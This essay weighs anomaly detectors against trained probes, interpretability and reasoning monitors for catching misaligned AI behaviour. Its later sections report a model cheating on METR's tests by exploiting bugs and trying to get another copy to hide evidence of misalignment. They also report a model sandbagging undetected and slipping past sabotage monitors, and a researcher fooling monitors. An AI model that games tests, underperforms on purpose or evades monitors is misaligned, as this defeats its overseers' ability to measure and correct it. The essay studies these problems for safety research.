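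Anomaly detection aims at both goals in this dispute, which are to catch problems that nobody anticipated and to do so without data that isolates the bad reasoning. For unanticipated problems, a detector picks out a case that deserves attention, and a sparse autoencoder's features may help someone work out what is unusual about it. The two methods compete more directly when no dataset isolates the bad reasoning, and SHIFT has the advantage when that reasoning is already present in every trusted case.

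### What an unexplained flag allows

An overseer can reject, delay or inspect a flagged plan without knowing why the detector flagged it. Johnston and colleagues propose that developers similarly investigate or discard flagged examples during training, so that the model doesn't learn from rewards it may have earned for bad reasons. These responses make sense when caution has few drawbacks and flags are rare.

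An unexplained flag helps her much less in deciding what to do next. She can't tell whether the AI was scheming, confused or solving a new problem well. She doesn't know which part of the plan to change, or whether other plans have the same fault.

Greenblatt's doubts about persuading other people with internal evidence also apply to anomaly scores, which contain no reasoning for investigators to read. In his post for Redwood Research, he allows that internal evidence could be enough if investigators read an AI's internal reasoning, find that it looks malign, and show that the malign parts predict what the AI does.

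Even interpretability that is far from complete could supply some of what is missing. In the earlier example, a detector catches all ten anomalies among a million normal cases but also raises 10,000 false alarms. If investigators with imperfect tools could correctly dismiss 99% of the false alarms while keeping nine of the ten real anomalies, they would be left with 100 false alarms and nine real cases. About one flag in 12 would then be real, compared with one in 1,000 before. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that current tools can do this for anomaly detectors. But the investigators would need to understand only the flagged cases, which is close to the kind of limited question that Google DeepMind's team wants interpretability to answer.

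## What must a detector show to earn more funding and researchers?

Few people work on anomaly detection. The most detailed public staffing estimates come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one.

| Approach | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering models | 100–200 |
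| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Interpretability for practical problems | 30–60 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| The Alignment Research Center's theory | 1–10 |

The last figure, from the survey's entry on *Heuristic explanations*, covers the center's whole theoretical programme, in which anomaly detection is now optional. Experimental anomaly detection has no entry of its own. Arb Research lists EleutherAI's study of many detectors under methods that use existing AI models to help align later ones, alongside papers on debates between AIs.

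Two people who helped start the experimental work now appear under other approaches. Arb Research lists Erik Jenner, who called for more experiments in 2024, under monitoring written reasoning. It lists Alex Mallen, first author of the original quirky models study, under AI control.

These figures are very rough. Arb Research's staff spent about two hours on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of the subjects. According to *Methodology*, they used only public information from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, and the same person can appear under several approaches, so the rows can't be added up. The ranges for control and for the Alignment Research Center's theory overlap.

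Another count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts all of technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents. Arb Research estimates more than 500 "in some sense" for the single category of training models to behave better, so the two counts must define the field differently. Interpretability clearly has many more people than anomaly detection, but the exact ratio is unknown.

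Arb Research doesn't collect funding figures, but Open Philanthropy published its priorities in *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving, expected to spend roughly $40 million on the call over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Control evaluations were among its favourite topics. It was also open to methods that use a model's internals without anyone understanding them, which would include anomaly detection. It had already paid for some of this work through a grant that funded two of the three researchers behind EleutherAI's study. But applications closed in April 2025, so the call is a poor guide to what funders want in late 2026.

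A few more researchers would be a large increase for anomaly detection and a small loss for interpretability, so modest evidence could justify hiring them. A company can rely on a detector only if the detector works when harmful cases are very rare.

### Ten harmful episodes in a million

Suppose a company records a million episodes of its AI's work. Ten are harmful, and reviewers have time to check about a thousand. The company therefore needs a threshold that flags only 0.1% of normal episodes.

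We can estimate how many harmful episodes this threshold catches by assuming that the scores of normal and harmful episodes follow two bell curves of equal spread. If we scale the scores so that normal episodes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 3.09, because only 0.1% of normal scores lie above it.

Harmful scores have a higher average, d. AUROC compares a random harmful score with a random normal one, and the difference between the two has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add up. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

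AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Share of harmful episodes caught = 1 − Φ(3.09 − d)

For an AUROC of 0.936, Φ⁻¹ is 1.522, so d is 1.414 × 1.522 = 2.15. The threshold is then 3.09 − 2.15 = 0.94 standard deviations above the average harmful score, and about 17% of harmful episodes score above it. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| AUROC | Average harmful score, d | Share of harmful episodes caught | Expected catches out of ten |
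|---|---|---|---|
| 0.791 | 1.15 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 0.936 | 2.15 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 0.986 | 3.11 | 51% | 5.1 |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 90% | 9.0 |

The first two rows use EleutherAI's best average scores on Llama and Mistral. Both scores come from detectors that could use the unlabeled test cases, where anomalies were common. The same calculation gives about 2% on Llama and 5% on Mistral for the local outlier factor, which has to score each case separately.

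These detectors would still help. If the reviewers picked a thousand episodes at random, they would find 0.01 harmful ones on average, and even the weakest detector in the table would help them find about 26 times as many. One catch may also be enough to start a wider investigation. If the detector catches each harmful episode independently, the chance of catching at least one of the ten is about 85% with an AUROC of 0.936 and 23% with 0.791. But if all ten have the same cause, their scores will probably be similar, and the detector may well miss them all. And if the first harmful episode is a catastrophe, catching a later one won't prevent it.

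Reviewing more episodes also helps, but even if reviewers could check ten thousand, the two detectors would catch only about 43% and 12% of the harmful ones.

The result depends mostly on assuming that the two curves have equal spread. The next table keeps the AUROC and the false alarm rate fixed and changes only the spread of the harmful scores.

| AUROC | Harmful scores half as spread out | Equal spread | Harmful scores twice as spread out |
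|---|---|---|---|
| 0.936 | 0.3% caught | 17% caught | 56% caught |
| 0.791 | Less than 0.001% caught | 3% caught | 26% caught |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.936 could catch more than half of the harmful episodes or almost none. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and a few harmless episodes with extreme scores would require a higher threshold.

Averaging AUROC over different tasks loses even more information. On Mistral, the detector with the 0.936 average scored 1.000 on addition and on questions about hemispheres, but 0.814 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If the scores for harmless and harmful cases formed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch nearly every harmful case in the first two tasks and about 3% in the third.

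Researchers should therefore measure the catch rate directly, at a false alarm rate that reviewers could handle, and report it for each task. This requires a lot of normal data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a thousand normal cases will produce about one false alarm, which is far too few to set the threshold reliably. Getting a hundred false alarms takes about 100,000 normal cases.

### Success on unfamiliar models

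A company will want to use a detector on its newest model, which the detector's designers won't have seen. But EleutherAI's detectors scored lower on Llama than on Mistral, and Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They also warn that real tasks will differ systematically from their artificial ones, and that a detector's performance could fall to chance.

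The results also show how easily a researcher could make a failure look like a partial success by reporting only the best scores. On the questions about whether a review is positive, the average score was 0.49 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama, but the best scores were 0.76 and 0.74. A developer couldn't repeat that success on a new model, because without labeled anomalies they couldn't know which detector and which layer would do best.

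In a convincing test, the designers would choose the detector, layers and threshold in advance. Someone else would then supply an unfamiliar model, along with harmful cases and many harmless but unusual ones.

Keenan and colleagues' weight-based detector is probably the best candidate for such a test, because it did well on backdoors in both Gemma and Llama. On the backdoor that responds to software engineers, it had an AUROC of 0.982. If the bell curves have equal spread, it would catch about 45% of the harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. That would be useful, but these were planted backdoors in small models.

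### Doing better than a trained probe

Where developers can label examples of the behaviour they fear, an anomaly detector has to compete with a probe trained on those examples.

Anthropic researchers had an early success in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. One of these models inserts security holes into code. The Anthropic researchers asked it whether it was doing something dangerous, and compared its activations when the answer was "yes" with those when the answer was "no". A probe that measured activations along the direction of this difference was good at detecting when the model was about to misbehave.

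This result is hard for anomaly detection to compete with, because the probe needed neither a trusted set nor any examples of the sabotage. The researchers found that the sleeper agents' activations represented the coming misbehaviour very prominently, which made it easy to detect. They left open whether this would also be true of a model that became deceptive without being trained to, but they thought that similar probes could become a useful part of AI control.

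Johnston and colleagues tried a related probe on their quirky models. They trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, because Bob's answers come from faulty rules, not deception. The table compares its results on Mistral with those of the local outlier factor, an anomaly detector fitted only to trusted cases.

| Questions | Misconception probe | Local outlier factor |
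|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | 0.842 | 0.846 |
| Is this sum correct? | 0.408 | 0.999 |
| Average over all sets of questions | 0.642 | 0.846 |

The probe and the anomaly detector did about equally well on hemispheres, perhaps because a false belief about where a city lies resembles the misconceptions in the probe's training data. On sums, where the wrong checking rule is unlike those misconceptions, the probe did worse than guessing and the anomaly detector was almost perfect. Supporters of anomaly detection would hope for this pattern, in which the detector has its advantage on behaviour that nobody thought to include in the examples.

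But this was a weak baseline. A probe trained on several of Bob's other faulty rules might have done much better on addition. Smith and colleagues' linear probe did well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so trained probes can generalise to some new cases.

A fairer test would train a probe on several known kinds of bad behaviour, then compare it with an anomaly detector on kinds left out of the training, at the same false alarm rate. Feng and colleagues came closest to this in 2026. Adding outlier detectors modestly improved their trained classifier on unfamiliar failures, which suggests that anomaly detectors are more likely to be worth funding as an addition to trained classifiers than as a replacement. They didn't test whether reading the internals of the AI under suspicion would help more.

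The examples used to train probes are also hard to label. One criticism of lie detectors that Arb Research lists is that it is hard to tell whether a model is deceiving people strategically or only producing a low-level reflex. It is also unclear whether a model playing a liar intends to deceive anyone. If researchers can't agree on which examples are deceptive, they may train a probe to detect the wrong thing. Anomaly detectors avoid this problem in training, but researchers still face it when testing them.

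### Adding to what people can already read

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and people or other AIs can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI tested this monitoring with 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found it far more effective than monitoring outputs alone.

An exercise by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, supports this. One of its researchers played the part of an AI and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for current models, which do most of their difficult thinking in writing.

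EleutherAI's experiments don't compare anomaly detectors with this kind of monitoring, because the quirky models only answered yes or no. Johnston and colleagues included one method that looked only at outputs, by rephrasing each question and measuring how much the model's answer changed. It scored 0.506 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. The detectors that used activations did much better, but the output-only method was crude, and it was the only one tested.

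For a company that already reads its model's reasoning, the most important measure of a detector is which additional cases it catches. Suppose the company's monitors catch eight of the ten harmful episodes in the earlier example. A detector with a 17% chance of catching each harmful episode will add only about a third of an episode on average. If it catches the same number overall, but mostly ones the monitors miss, it could add nearly two. Its AUROC might be the same in either case. Researchers should therefore run detectors and reasoning monitors on the same episodes and report how much their catches overlap.

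A detector could also be worth having because it needs less computation. Monitoring at a large scale can take a lot of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have the model use tools, at a "significant compute cost". But a detector used as a first check would have to miss very few harmful episodes, since nobody would review the episodes it cleared.

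A detector must also stay reliable when developers train a model against it, and most of the evidence on this comes from small models with planted backdoors.

### Has the need grown?

Redwood's researchers had to create artificial examples of tampering for their 2023 benchmark. By June 2026, a commercial model was cheating on tests often enough to make one of the best-known measures of AI progress unreliable.

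METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task didn't allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The time horizon estimate depended enormously on how METR scored those attempts.

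| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but any cheating it misses counts as success and makes the model look more capable.

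This cheating is a form of measurement tampering, since a good score no longer means that the model did the task. It matches the original worry much better than a Python program about a diamond does, because the model found the shortcuts itself. If METR or OpenAI could sort these runs into honest and dishonest, the runs would make a valuable test for detectors.

However, METR caught this cheating without an anomaly detector. It used the model through OpenAI's API and could read the model's raw written reasoning, but it doesn't mention having access to activations. It even found the model's obvious faults somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, monitored its own use of the model extensively, and told METR about incidents. METR thought these practices would probably also reveal more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power.

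METR added that it could become *more* worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but it also cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

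GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks later, closely fits METR's description. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged roughly half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without getting caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

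The worrying results call for some caution because they come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, which measure the model's ability to do so rather than its tendency. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra may also be better behaved than Sol. But fewer flags are good news only if the monitors work as well on Astra as on Sol, and OpenAI's own results cast some doubt on that.

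OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. This strengthens the case for reading a model's internals, but it supports anomaly detection less strongly, because trained probes and interpretability tools could meet the same need, and the restrictions of AI control could make that need less pressing.

Researchers outside the companies also lack the access they need to test detectors on the models that have increased demand for them. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitors, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems. Testing an anomaly detector on such a model takes similar access, to its activations or weights. EleutherAI could run its experiments because it used Mistral and Llama, whose weights are public. Unless a company like OpenAI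 runs the tests itself or lets outsiders run them, nobody will find out whether the detectors work on its models.
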